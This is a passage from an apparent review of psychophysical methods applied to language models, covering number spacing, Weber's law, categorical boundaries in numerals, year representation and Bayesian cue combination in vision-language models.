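All these measures assume that responses vary, but a model's responses don't vary at a temperature of zero. Zhou ran the unsteered model on the 65 buildings eight times at that temperature and got identical ratings. Even with random sampling, the variation can be small. When Dong and colleagues repeated their test with a different random seed, each of nine models gave the same answer as before on 93 to 100 percent of the questions. This raises the question of what produces the slope of a model's psychometric function.

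Consider a model that must answer "yes" or "no", and let its score for "yes" exceed its score for "no" by k(x − x₀), where x is the stimulus strength. If the program always takes the higher score, the yes-rate jumps from 0 to 1 at x₀. If it samples at temperature T, the yes-rate is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − x₀)/T))

This is a valid psychometric function, but the experimenter sets its slope by choosing the temperature T. The threshold x₀ is the same at every temperature, so it is safer to report than the slope.

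Temperature affects d′ as well. Suppose the difference in scores is +2 for every signal and −2 for every noise item. At a temperature of 1, the hit and false-alarm rates are .88 and .12, and d′ is 2.4. At a temperature of 2, the rates are .73 and .27, and d′ is 1.2, even though the model itself hasn't changed. A d′ calculated from sampled answers is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature, and comparing two models at different temperatures could be meaningless. Using the difference in log probabilities avoids the problem.

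Repeating the same prompt reveals something about how stable a model's judgment is when the model reasons in writing before it answers, but not when it answers with a single word. In written reasoning, each sampled word becomes part of the input for the next, so a chance choice early on can change the rest of the computation.

When a model always gives the same answer to the same stimulus, the useful variation comes from differences between stimuli. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues drew new noise patches at each contrast, and Dong and colleagues used many different tools and rooms for each evidence score. The slope and d′ then describe how consistently the model treats items that the experimenter considers equivalent. They will change if the items become more or less alike, so they describe the model together with a particular set of stimuli. How much data an experiment really has also depends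 on how many different stimuli it uses, because running one question a hundred times gives very little information about other questions. Dong and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole situations, keeping all the questions about each one together.

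## Do models represent quantities and categories the way perception does?

Thresholds measured at many stimulus strengths show how an observer's internal scale is spaced. Under Weber's law, the smallest noticeable difference is a constant share of the stimulus:

ΔS/S = k

Here S is the size of the stimulus, ΔS is the smallest noticeable difference, and k is the Weber fraction.

The American psychologist S. S. Stevens later proposed a law for the strength of the sensation itself:

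ψ = aS^β

The perceived strength is ψ, the constant a sets the units, and the exponent β describes the spacing. When β is 1, equal steps in the stimulus feel equal. Human exponents range from about 0.33 for brightness to about 3.5 for electric shock. Doubling the light makes it look only 26 percent brighter, while doubling the current makes the shock feel 11 times as strong. As β approaches zero, the spacing becomes logarithmic, because (S^β − 1)/β approaches ln S.

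Efficient coding offers a reason for such compression. An observer with a limited number of distinguishable internal levels conveys the most information by using them all equally often, so common values should get more levels than rare ones. If the frequency of a value s falls as 1/s, values between 1 and 10 occur as often in total as values between 10 and 100, and both ranges should get the same number of levels. The number of levels up to s then grows with ln s, and each level covers a range proportional to s, which gives Weber's law.

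Numbers in text roughly follow this pattern. For his study of Weber's law, Cacioli counted six million mentions of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in web documents and found that the frequency of a number s fell as 1/s^0.77. A language model learns from such text but has none of the brain's limits on energy or firing rates. If it also spaces numbers logarithmically, the statistics of the text may be enough to produce the compression.

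### Logarithmic, linear or digit by digit?

Earlier experiments seemed to give three incompatible answers to the question of how models represent numbers.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, argued that language models space numbers logarithmically. They gave six models prompts that repeated several numbers, such as "12=12, 995=995, 103=", and recorded the activations at the last equals sign. They used principal component analysis, which was not given the numbers' values, to find the direction along which these activations varied most. In five of the six models, the numbers lay along this direction in nearly the right order. The researchers also measured the factor by which the gaps between successive powers of ten grew, which is 1 on a logarithmic scale and 10 on a linear one. It was 1.05 for Mistral-7B and between 0.54 and 1.33 for the others,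 so all six were much closer to logarithmic.

Part of this order may come from the length of the numerals. Random letter strings of matching lengths were also well ordered in Mistral-7B and Pythia-2.8B, with a rank correlation of .89 in both. However, the main direction explained only about half as much of the variation for these strings as it did for numbers.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) argue for linear encoding in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They trained linear probes on the activations of two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B reading addition problems with numbers of up to ten digits. The probes' predictions correlated very highly with the true values, and more flexible probes did no better. But the probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, which the researchers chose for numerical stability. So "linear" in the title describes the readout, a weighted sum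 of activations, rather than the spacing of the numbers. If the spacing were logarithmic, we would expect a weighted sum to recover the logarithm, as it did here.

A probe trained on the raw numbers can do well on a logarithmic curve if the range is short. The logarithm departs from a straight line by only about 2 percent of its total rise between 100 and 120, but by 58 percent between 1 and 1,000. A probe can also straighten a curve by combining many directions in the activations, and training it on the numbers encourages this. The spacing that a supervised method finds therefore partly reflects its target. When AlQuabeh and colleagues switched to a method that uses the numbers as its target, the growth factor for Mistral-7B rose from 1.05 to about 15, with a large margin of error.

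Neither result explains how models do exact arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues' probes came within 1 percent of the true number less than half the time. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, proposed that models represent each digit separately. They noticed that when Llama 3 8B added several numbers, its wrong answers were usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in a single digit, it was right 94 percent of the time if the units differed, 97 percent if the tens did and 92 percent if the hundreds did. If the model represented numbers on a single scale of size, a difference in the hundreds should have been the easiest to judge.

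Levy and Geva looked for digits in the activations by placing the values 0 to 9 around a circle and training a probe to predict each digit's position on it. On numbers held out of training, the probes recovered every digit correctly 91 percent of the time in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral-7B. Accuracy was below 20 percent for most other number bases. Llama's tokenizer encodes any number below 1,000 as a single token, so it cannot have imposed this structure. Rotating a digit halfway around its circle should add or subtract 5, turning 375 into 325, for example. This intervention produced exactly the intended number 10 to 15 percent of the time and came close about half the time. The digit representation therefore affects the output, but it may not be the only one that does.

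Some of Zhu and colleagues' own evidence also suggests that models represent digits separately. While Mistral-7B added 5678 and 1234, they replaced its activations at the digit 5 with those from a run in which the first number was 9999. The answer became 10,912, which is 9678 plus 1234. Replacing the activations at the last digit changed only that digit, even though a probe could decode the whole number from them.

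A model could well have both a rough representation of a number's size and an exact one of its digits, but the rough one may not form a line. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) started from a report that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts along a curve, and looked for similar curves in Gemma-2 and Qwen3-4B. Bracket depth and table columns formed such curves. For numbers in ordinary web text, linear probes could partly recover the order of magnitude, but the average activations for each order of magnitude spread over four or five dimensions, with no clear progression along them. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examined 17 models of up to 72 billion parameters and found individual neurons tuned to number size in all of them. Some neurons responded more strongly as numbers grew, while others responded most to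 a particular size, and which type seemed typical depended on how the researchers selected the neurons.

### A registered test of the spacing

Cacioli thought the disagreement came from the methods and tried to resolve it with representational similarity analysis. He registered his hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Besides the 26 numbers, he used 19 durations from one second to one year and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. The main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and he added Qwen-2.5-7B after registration.

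The registered test covered the later half of the layers. Logarithmic spacing predicted the distances between activations better than even spacing did at every one of these layers, in both main models and for all three kinds of quantity. The rank correlations with the logarithmic prediction ranged from .68 to .96. For numbers in Llama, they reached .93 to .96 at the best layers, compared with .51 to .69 for even spacing. In Qwen, where 14 layers were tested, the correlations were somewhat lower. The base version of Llama matched the instruction-tuned one, so the spacing must arise during pretraining.

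The fitted Stevens exponent for numbers was about 0.01, so the scale is practically logarithmic and more compressed than the simplest efficient-coding argument predicts. If frequency falls as 1/s^0.77, the number of levels up to s grows as s^0.23, so the exponent should be about 0.23. Cacioli suggests that the lack of biological limits, or the need to represent many kinds of information in the same activations, might explain the extra compression. He never varied the training text, so the link between number frequencies and spacing remains a correlation.

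Rank correlations also cannot distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves that flatten similarly. For durations in Llama, a power law fit better than the logarithm at 9 of the 16 layers.

Cacioli checked whether the number of digits could explain the result. Digit count alone accounted for 8 to 15 percent of the variation in distances, compared with 55 to 63 percent for the logarithm of size. This rules out a simple effect of length, but it doesn't test Levy and Geva's proposal, which concerns the value of each digit. Nearly all of Cacioli's numbers above 9 are round, so their last digits hardly vary, and his data were unlikely to reveal a representation of those digits. His results are strong evidence of compressed spacing for these numbers, but they don't establish how much digit structure exists alongside it.

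### From spacing to judgments

If models used this scale to compare numbers, their accuracy should depend on the ratio between the numbers. To discourage digit-by-digit comparison, Cacioli wrote the numbers in different formats and asked, for instance, which was larger, "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". The ratios ranged from 1.05 to 3.

| Model | Correct | Weber fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
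| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | not given |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |

Cacioli puts the human range for numbers at 0.10 to 0.25. The estimates for Llama and Qwen fall within that range, but their intervals are wide enough to include much better or worse discrimination. Ratio predicted accuracy better than absolute difference did in these two models, while the reverse was true of Mistral.

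Llama's raw accuracy makes the comparison with people look even weaker. It was right on 75.2 percent of pairs that differed by 5 percent, but still wrong on 11 percent of pairs in which one number was three times the other. A threefold difference is far above any human threshold, so those errors are more likely lapses, such as misreading "three dozen", than failures to tell the numbers apart. The figure of 0.20 must also depend heavily on the fitted curve and on its correction for position preferences.

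Ratio effects also appear with ordinary numerals. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model that had seen 8,192 examples chose the larger of two three-digit numbers with 97 percent accuracy when one was half the other, and 68 percent when they differed by a fifteenth. People show a similar effect. But numbers with a ratio near 1 also tend to share their first digit, so a system that compared digits could produce the same decline. Levy and Geva avoid this problem by using pairs that differ in only one digit, and for those pairs the size of the difference hardly mattered.

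Cacioli interpreted Mistral's results as a failure to use its number representation when comparing numbers. His main evidence was a control with plain digits, in which Llama scored 99.9 percent and Mistral scored 50 percent because it always favoured one answer position. But both models scored above 97 percent on the digit comparisons in his patching experiment, and Mistral scored at least 99.9 percent on another digit comparison task in his later study of categories. Mistral can therefore compare numerals, and its 50 percent score probably comes from the prompt.

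The results for time and distance need similar caution. Llama and Mistral scored about chance on these comparisons (47 to 50 percent), even though their activations for these quantities were logarithmically spaced. Cacioli treats this as an important case of representation without competence. However, the questions mixed units, such as one year and 200 days. When he checked the activations, those for equal quantities in different units were less similar than those for different quantities in the same unit. He had planned in his registration to switch to a single unit if this happened, but he did not run that test, reasoning that performance would stay at chance. Failure to convert units therefore remains a plausible explanation for the low scores.

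Some models perform above chance when comparing quantities in different units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters questions like "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply as they became nearly equal. Accuracy plotted against the ratio of the two quantities looks like a psychometric function for a single scale of length.

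The researchers then tested whether the models used such a scale by fitting simple regressions to Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences between metric lengths. When two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, their true difference explained only 2 percent of the variation in the model's preferences. Two crude cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 76 percent. These cues can conflict. When the model compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, the larger number favours the wrong answer and the larger unit favours the right one. Changing the activations that carried the differences in number and unit also shifted the answers more reliably than changing those that carried the two converted lengths. Accuracy that depends on the ratio between quantities is therefore weak evidence for a Weber-like scale, because separate cues can produce it too.

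### Layers and noise

Cacioli also tested whether the scale he found in the activations influenced the answers. He trained a probe to predict the logarithm of a number, then shifted activations along the probe's direction while the model made comparisons, using ten random directions as controls. At layer 5 of Llama, shifts along the probe's direction changed the answer probabilities 4.1 times as much as shifts along a random one, and larger shifts had larger effects. At layer 23, where the spacing was most clearly logarithmic, the ratio was only 1.2. The paper's table and text give different absolute sizes for the late effect, so the ratio is the safer measure.

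The contrast between early and late layers comes mostly from Llama, since the corresponding ratios in Mistral were 2.9 and 2.3. Cacioli registered the layer comparison only as an exploratory analysis. He switched it to mixed-format questions after the main patching test, in which the models were so accurate on plain digits that patching had almost nothing to change. The probe's direction is also uncertain, because many different directions would have fitted so few numbers perfectly. Cacioli confirmed that the main axis of variation in the activations tracked the logarithm of size, but he did not try several independent directions.

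Late layers might also matter in a way that a shift along one straight direction cannot reveal, or the model may already have used the information by then. When Zhu and colleagues patched the number tokens in Mistral-7B, sums changed a great deal before layer 14 and very little after layer 20, where changes at the last token mattered instead. An orderly scale could therefore remain at the number tokens after the model had stopped using it.

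Weber's law depends on noise as well as spacing. It requires constant noise if sizes are spaced logarithmically, or noise that grows in proportion to size (scalar variability) if they are spaced evenly. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) went back to the activations for the 26 numbers and measured how much they varied for each number across the five carrier sentences. He fitted this spread as n^α, where n is the number. He expected an α of 1 if models had the noise found in biological systems, but α was negative in all three models he tested, including base Llama, meaning that the spread tended to shrink as the numbers grew.

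An α of 1 is the right benchmark only for an evenly spaced scale, though, because on a logarithmic scale an α of 0 gives Weber's law. Across all dimensions of the activations, α was between −0.03 and −0.05, fairly close to 0. Along the main axis of number size, it was −0.19 in instruction-tuned Llama, so the spread at 1,000 would be about a quarter of the spread at 1. If this spread limited the model's judgments, its Weber fraction would shrink as numbers grew, violating Weber's law despite the logarithmic spacing.

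The spread probably does not work like noise. A number's spread correlated at about .84 with how often the number appears in text, probably because common numbers occur in more varied contexts. The spread across five fixed sentences reflects this dependence on context rather than the trial-to-trial noise of a human observer.

### Do boundaries between numbers act like perceptual categories?

When a speech sound changes gradually from one consonant to another, listeners easily tell apart two sounds on opposite sides of the boundary between the consonants, but struggle to tell apart two sounds that differ just as much on the same side. Psychologists call this categorical perception. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for a similar effect where numbers gain a digit, at 10 and 100, in six models of 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters from the Llama,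 Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families.

He compared plain logarithmic spacing with a model that adds a fixed distance whenever two numbers x and y lie on opposite sides of the boundary:

d = |log x − log y| + λB

The additive model adds λB to the logarithmic distance between two numbers, where B is 1 if they are on opposite sides of the category boundary and 0 otherwise. Cacioli set λ to 1 in advance instead of fitting it. With natural logarithms, this increases the distance between 9 and 10 from 0.105 to 1.105 and leaves the distance between 10 and 11 at 0.095.

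The additive model predicted the activations better in all six language models, at every layer in the registered range. Adding the boundary at 10 raised the average rank correlation by .02 to .09 for numbers from 4 to 20, and adding the boundary at 100 raised it by .16 to .48 for numbers from 70 to 130. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as the average step between other neighbouring numbers.

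Adding a boundary at an arbitrary place shouldn't improve the predictions, and at 15 it made them worse in all six models. At 150 it improved them by .01 to .04, though Cacioli suspects that the boundary at 100 affected this control. These improvements are tiny compared with those at 100, but in instruction-tuned Llama the arbitrary boundary at 150 gained .017, not much less than the .023 gained by the real one at 10. So the evidence for a special boundary is much stronger at 100 than at 10, at least in this model.

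To test whether learned categories could produce the same pattern, Cacioli used temperatures, with a boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C. The additive model did worse than plain spacing in all six language models, and he concludes that knowing a category is not enough to produce the warping. However, "hot" and "cold" have no sharp boundary, and whether 20°C counts as warm depends on whether it describes a room or a bath. In four of the six language models, adding a boundary at 22°C also worsened the fit less than adding one at an arbitrary temperature, by the widest margin in Qwen. The two tests used different temperature ranges, so this is not good evidence for a category effect, but it makes the negative result less clear-cut.

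Another control replaced the numbers with 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". Without information about their order, the words showed no consistent boundary effect. When the prompt listed them in order, the additive model gained between .004 and .017. Phi-3.5-mini arranged the ordered words almost perfectly, but its boundary effect was only .007, compared with .087 for real numbers. An orderly scale alone evidently doesn't create a strong boundary effect.

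These controls suggest that the warping depends on something specific to written numerals. In four of the five model families, numbers also gain a token when they gain a digit, so the input changes abruptly. Llama's tokenizer encodes both 9 and 10 as single tokens, yet Llama still showed the effect. Cacioli infers that a change in the number of characters is enough to produce it. But a single token for 10 does not directly show the model that the numeral has two characters. Llama must have learned the difference from how people use these numerals in text, so its effect cannot come from the input format alone. The effect at 10 was smallest in Llama, which fits Cacioli's view that extra tokens amplify it.

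The behavioural evidence for categorical perception is weak. In people, the term usually implies that observers switch labels sharply at a category boundary and are better at telling two items apart when the items fall on opposite sides of it. When asked whether numbers had one digit or two, Gemma switched at exactly 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12, while the other models gave no usable boundary. Discrimination accuracy could not show a peak at the boundary, because four models were almost perfect at choosing the larger number and the other two answered at chance. In all four accurate models, the chosen answer had a somewhat larger lead over the alternative when the pair crossed a boundary, but this could be because the models used digit count as a shortcut, since a number with more digits is always larger.

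Cacioli tested the causal role of the boundary only in instruction-tuned Llama. At layer 5, a shift along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers changed the model's confidence 70 times as much as a random shift did. The absolute effect was about 34 times smaller at layer 16, where the boundary was clearer in the activations. Shifting along the same direction raised confidence at layer 5 but lowered it at layer 8, so the direction probably does not represent a single stable category throughout the model.

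The warping seems to reflect how people write and use numerals more than it reflects categorical perception. Spelling the numbers out would help to settle the question, because "ten" does not differ from "nine" by anything like an extra digit. If the jump remained, the written form of the numeral could not be its only cause. Cacioli proposes a different test, which is to give the model the same numerals through another tokenizer.

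### How models space calendar years

Calendar years are also written as numbers, but people often judge them by their distance from the present. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, a million ratings per model. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-flash and ten open Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. As a control, the researchers asked for the same ratings but called the years "numbers".

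They compared three predictions of the ratings. One was the difference between the logarithms of the two years, and another was the number of characters one would have to change to turn one year into the other. The third measured distance from a reference year R on a logarithmic scale:

d = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||

This version applies to years i and j on the same side of R. For years on opposite sides, the distance is the sum of the two logarithms. With R set to 2025 and base-10 logarithms, 2005 and 2015 are 0.30 apart, while 1615 and 1625 are 0.01 apart.

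For "numbers", the plain logarithm predicted most models' ratings best. For "years", the version centred on 2025 did best in most models, and the pattern was clearer in larger ones. The spacing between the same digits therefore depended on what they stood for, which a fixed effect of the written form cannot explain.

Li and colleagues set R to 2025 in advance because fitting it to the ratings generally gave results they could not interpret. They then looked for the point where neighbouring years seemed least similar, and found a relatively clear one in only five models, at 2010, 2011, 2012, 2020 and 2024. These models seem to distinguish recent years best, but the data don't show that they all treat 2025 as the present.

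Li and colleagues also examined the neurons and activations inside the ten open models. Between 0.7 and 1.7 percent of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks responded much more when the same digits followed "Year" than when they followed "Number". In several of the larger models, the average response of the most selective neurons was lowest near the present and rose towards the past and future. In the best-fitting layer of Qwen2.5-72B, logarithmic distance from 2025 explained 76 percent of the variation for past years. Probes showed that early layers mostly carried the plain numerical distance, while later layers carried more information about distance from the reference year. The researchers did not alter these neurons or activations to see whether the ratings changed, so this evidence is correlational.

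Much of the pattern may come from the text itself. Li and colleagues found a similar structure in three embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. Years in the distant past clustered together, as did future years, for which the training text contains few distinct events. Efficient coding would predict something similar if writers mention recent years most often, because models should then distinguish most finely between years near the present. But Li and colleagues did not count how often each year appears in the training text, so they could not check whether the spacing follows those frequencies.

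## Do models combine uncertain cues as human observers do?

An observer with an orderly internal scale must still decide what to answer when a stimulus is unclear. Someone who glimpses a wooden block gets only a rough measurement of its length, but can improve the estimate by considering how long such blocks usually are or by also feeling it. Psychologists compare people's answers with those of an ideal observer, a calculation of the best possible estimate from uncertain information. Researchers have recently done the same with language models.

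### The ideal observer

Suppose the blocks in an experiment average 50 mm in length, with a standard deviation of 20 mm, and the observer's measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 mm. What the observer knows about typical lengths is the prior. If lengths and errors both follow normal distributions, the best estimate is a weighted average of the measurement and the prior mean. The weight on the prior is

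w_prior = σₓ² / (σₓ² + σₚ²)

where σₓ is the measurement noise and σₚ the spread of the prior. Here the weight is .2, so a measurement of 80 mm leads to an estimate of 74 mm. If poor light doubles the noise, the weight rises to .5 and the estimate falls to 65 mm. This pull is called regression toward the mean, or central tendency. It biases answers for unusually long and short blocks, but it reduces the typical error, in poor light from 20 mm to about 14 mm. People show the same pattern with time. As *Context-specific and context-invariant computations of interval timing* explains, they tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones.

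With two cues, such as sight and touch, the ideal observer weights each by its reliability, which is one divided by its variance:

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The second formula gives the variance of the combined estimate. If the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the weights are .2 and .8. Cues that indicate 50 and 55 mm then give an estimate of 54 mm, with a standard deviation of about .89, lower than that of either cue alone. A simple average would have a standard deviation of 1.12, so an observer who doesn't know which cue to trust can get a less precise estimate by using both than by using the better one alone. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* lists the assumptions behind the formulas: each cue is right on average, and the errors are normal and independent.

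In the best-known human experiment, described in *The effect of active hand movement on visually perceived depth direction*, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge widths by sight and touch. When they added noise to the visual cue, people relied more on touch. People don't always combine cues optimally, though. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, 24 of 30 participants judged weight more precisely with sight and touch together than with their better single cue, but the group was less precise than the formula predicts.

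### Testing nine models on lengths, positions and distances

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (December 2025) adapted these experiments to nine models. Its benchmark, BayesBench, is different from the one of the same name in Samanta, Magesh and colleagues' *BayesBench* (2026), which tests how models update beliefs over a conversation.

The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. For the first three tasks, they received text, an image or both. The text showed the lines as keyboard characters and described the path in words. Each task had three sessions with different but overlapping ranges of stimuli, and each prompt included earlier stimuli from the session and the model's answers to them.

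The researchers then varied the uncertainty. They blurred the images, either by a constant amount or increasingly over the session, and changed the number of earlier trials in the prompt to 3 or 20. In other conditions, they used the prompt to warn the model that the data were noisy and tell it to "behave like a Bayesian observer", or to give it a range for ten earlier observations.

GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the most accurate, with errors similar to or smaller than those of human volunteers. To see how well a model combined cues, the researchers used the reliability formula to combine its separate answers to the text and the image, then compared the result with its answer when given both.

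GPT-5 Mini was accurate but combined cues poorly. On the path task, its error was .01 with text and .2 with images, on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range scores 1. If these errors are treated as standard deviations, the image should get about 1/400 of the weight, yet it still affected the model's answers when the model had both cues. GPT-5 Mini was the only model whose reasoning the researchers couldn't switch off. It had probably calculated the distance from the written directions, and a second, noisy cue can't improve an exact calculation.

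Llama-4 Maverick combined cues better than its accuracy would suggest. When it received text and image together, its errors were smaller than those from combining its separate text and image answers with the reliability formula. A model can beat the formula because the formula is optimal only among weighted averages, and a model with both inputs in its prompt can use one to interpret the other. Consistent with this, a more flexible statistical model predicted Llama's combined answers better than any weighted average did.

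The version of the formula that doesn't use the true values estimates a cue's reliability from how little the model's answers vary, so a model that gave almost the same answer to every image would seem to have a very reliable image cue. The researchers also used a version calibrated against the true values, which avoids this problem.

### When text and image disagree

Giving a model two conflicting cues shows more directly how much weight it gives each. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) did this with four open models, including Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma3-4B, in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. In one of their 2,765 examples, a photograph showed a blue sky and a passage described it as grey. They blurred the image to six levels and randomly replaced between none and all of the passage's words.

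For a choice between two answers, the ideal observer multiplies odds, or equivalently adds their logarithms. If the passage alone favours "grey" by 8 to 1, the image alone favours "blue" by 4 to 1, and neither answer is likelier beforehand, the combined odds are 2 to 1 for "grey". An unreliable source gives odds closer to even, so its influence shrinks without any separate adjustment. Barua and colleagues allowed for bias by adding a weight for each source:

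s = π₀ + β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V

Here s is the log odds of the passage's answer when the model has both sources, and π₀ is the log odds when it has neither. The evidence terms e_T and e_V are the shifts in log odds that the passage and the image each produce alone. The ideal observer gives both terms a weight of 1. With a text weight of 0.6 and an image weight of 1, the passage's 8 to 1 odds would shrink to about 3.5 to 1, and the model would narrowly favor "blue".

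The researchers fitted the weights on conditions in which at most one source was degraded, and used them to predict the models' preferences when both were. The predictions explained 69 to 86 percent of the variation, depending on the model. A rule that followed only the more confident source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less, and the unbiased ideal observer explained 14 to 32 points less. The fitted weights worked almost as well for new kinds of degradation, such as blacking out pixels or making the passage vaguer. These models seem to blend the two sources rather than switch between them, but with biased weights.

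A model can follow the text often without being biased toward it. Qwen3.5-4B gave text about 0.6 times the weight it gave images, but still preferred the passage's answer in some datasets because a passage that states the answer is stronger evidence than a picture that needs interpreting. For this model, the text evidence was 1.4 to 2.9 times as strong as the image evidence on undamaged inputs.

Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, ran a similar test on four other open models. All the cue weights were below 1 (.59 to .90 for images and .61 to .78 for text), so images and text together moved the models less than their separate effects would predict. Two LLaVA models overweighted text relative to images, InternVL3-8B underweighted it, and Qwen2-VL-7B was nearly balanced. Three of the models ran with their parameters compressed to 4 bits, which may have affected the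 exact values.

The test also controlled for a bias toward particular answers. For example, a photograph of a cat captioned "dog" was paired with a photograph of a dog captioned "cat". A model that consistently follows either the image or the caption should give different answers to the two. In 28 to 41 percent of pairs, the models gave the same answer both times, which suggests a preference for the concept itself. With only one photograph from each pair, this preference would look like reliance on whichever source happened to match it.

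How much a model relies on each source can also depend on the task. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) degraded either text or images in steps. On arithmetic problems, five of six open models changed their preferences more when the text became hard to read than when the image did. When a chart contradicted a written report, all six changed more when the chart became hard to read. This reversal remained after adjusting for how much each kind of degradation reduced accuracy on its own. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash showed the same pattern on charts.

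But in the arithmetic test, the image and the text contained two different problems, so the model could only choose which one to answer. Cue combination in the strict sense requires both cues to bear on a single quantity. The chart and the report did address the same question, but the report stated the relevant figure in words, while the model had to locate it in the chart. Either difference could have contributed to the reversal.

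### Why might estimates regress toward the mean?

The December 2025 benchmark also examined the pull of a prior. The researchers fitted three main kinds of observer to the models' answers. A linear observer gives answers along a straight line, y = wx + b, where x is the true value. A static Bayesian observer mixes each measurement with a fixed prior mean μₚ, so on average it answers

y = (1 − w_prior)x + w_prior·μₚ

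This is also a straight line, so a good fit can't show that a model uses a prior. The third observer uses a Kalman filter to update its estimate after every trial. It counted as Bayesian in the comparison, and the linear family had no equivalent, so evidence for "Bayesian" behaviour could partly reflect a dependence on recent trials.

Because a static fit is weak evidence, the researchers looked instead at how the fitted prior weight changed. They chose five manipulations that should increase it: the two kinds of blur, the two prompts and the longer history. For each one, a model scored +1 if the weight rose or stayed the same, −1 if it fell, and 0 if it became so high that the model was nearly ignoring the stimulus. Over three tasks, this gives a consistency score between −15 and +15. The published task scores add up to 11.9 for GPT-5 Mini and 10.9 for Llama-4 Maverick, compared with 0.7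 to 6.8 for the other models. A model whose weight rose and fell at random would score about zero, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (0.7) and Mistral 24B (1.6).

GPT-5 Mini thus had the highest consistency score despite its poor cue combination. One possible reason is that an unchanged weight counts as a success, so a model accurate enough to show no pull in either condition would still gain a point. A rise in the weight is also ambiguous, because a model that can't read a blurred image might give the average of its recent answers or a number it tends to give anyway, and both would look like greater reliance on a prior.

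Several controls could help separate these explanations.

| Control | What it tests | In the benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same stimulus in sessions with different ranges | A fixed favourite number pulls toward the same value in every session | Yes |
| Reverse or shuffle the earlier trials | Copying recent answers depends on their order, while a fixed prior does not | Reversed, but not part of the consistency score |
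| Use a skewed or two-peaked set of stimuli | A learned prior favours the common values, not just the average | No, all sets were uniform |
| Change the answer scale, or ask for a choice between two stimuli | A preference for certain numbers changes or disappears | Not reported |

Experiments on people show why the controls matter. *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases* measured regression and the influence of the previous trial separately, and found that neither a static Bayesian model nor one updated after each trial predicted the previous trial's influence well. Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012), in *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, used skewed and two-peaked sets of durations to study the priors people had learned. *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response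 range-dependent biases in heading estimation* changed the range of available answers but not the range of stimuli, and found that people's estimates of their direction of motion scaled with the range of answers.

Language models also have number preferences that could distort their estimates. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), when models recommended investment plans without web search, 89 to 100 percent of the percentages they gave were multiples of 5. Rounding alone wouldn't cause regression, because it moves some answers up and others down. Avoiding the ends of a scale would, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found that models did this when giving clinical scores, even after seeing scored examples. The preferences also vary with the task. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), post-trained models avoided round numbers when they could pick any number in a range, but base models did not.

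Numbers in the prompt can have a similar effect. All seven models in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) moved their estimates toward a number that had just appeared in the prompt. This makes it harder to interpret the benchmark condition that gave models a range of earlier values. Errors grew when that range was deliberately misleading. That would happen with an ideal observer that trusted the range, but also with a model that shifted its estimates toward any number in the prompt.

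### Changing the prior and the evidence separately

A stronger test varies the prior independently of the evidence. A prompt can state the prior, as Laubrock's did by giving the share of AI-written texts, or rely on what the model already knows. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Variable names provide priors*, testing DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models predicted a number from two named inputs after seeing worked examples based on physical formulas.

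At first, both inputs had the same value in every example, so the examples couldn't show which input played which role. If distance always equals time, for instance, speed is always 1, and dividing either input by the other gives that answer. The models relied on the inputs' names, and swapping the names reversed the predicted relationship. The researchers then replaced some examples with ones that contradicted the names. As they replaced more, the predictions gradually shifted to match the new examples, and a Bayesian observer model described the rate of this shift well for four of the five language models.

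The same trade-off appeared in 20 real datasets. Adding the variable names raised the median share of variation that the models' predictions explained (R²) by .34 with five examples but only .04 with 100, as expected if the names act as a prior that matters less as data accumulate. A preference for round numbers can't explain why exchanging two names reverses a prediction, so the reversal is better evidence for a prior than regression toward the mean is.

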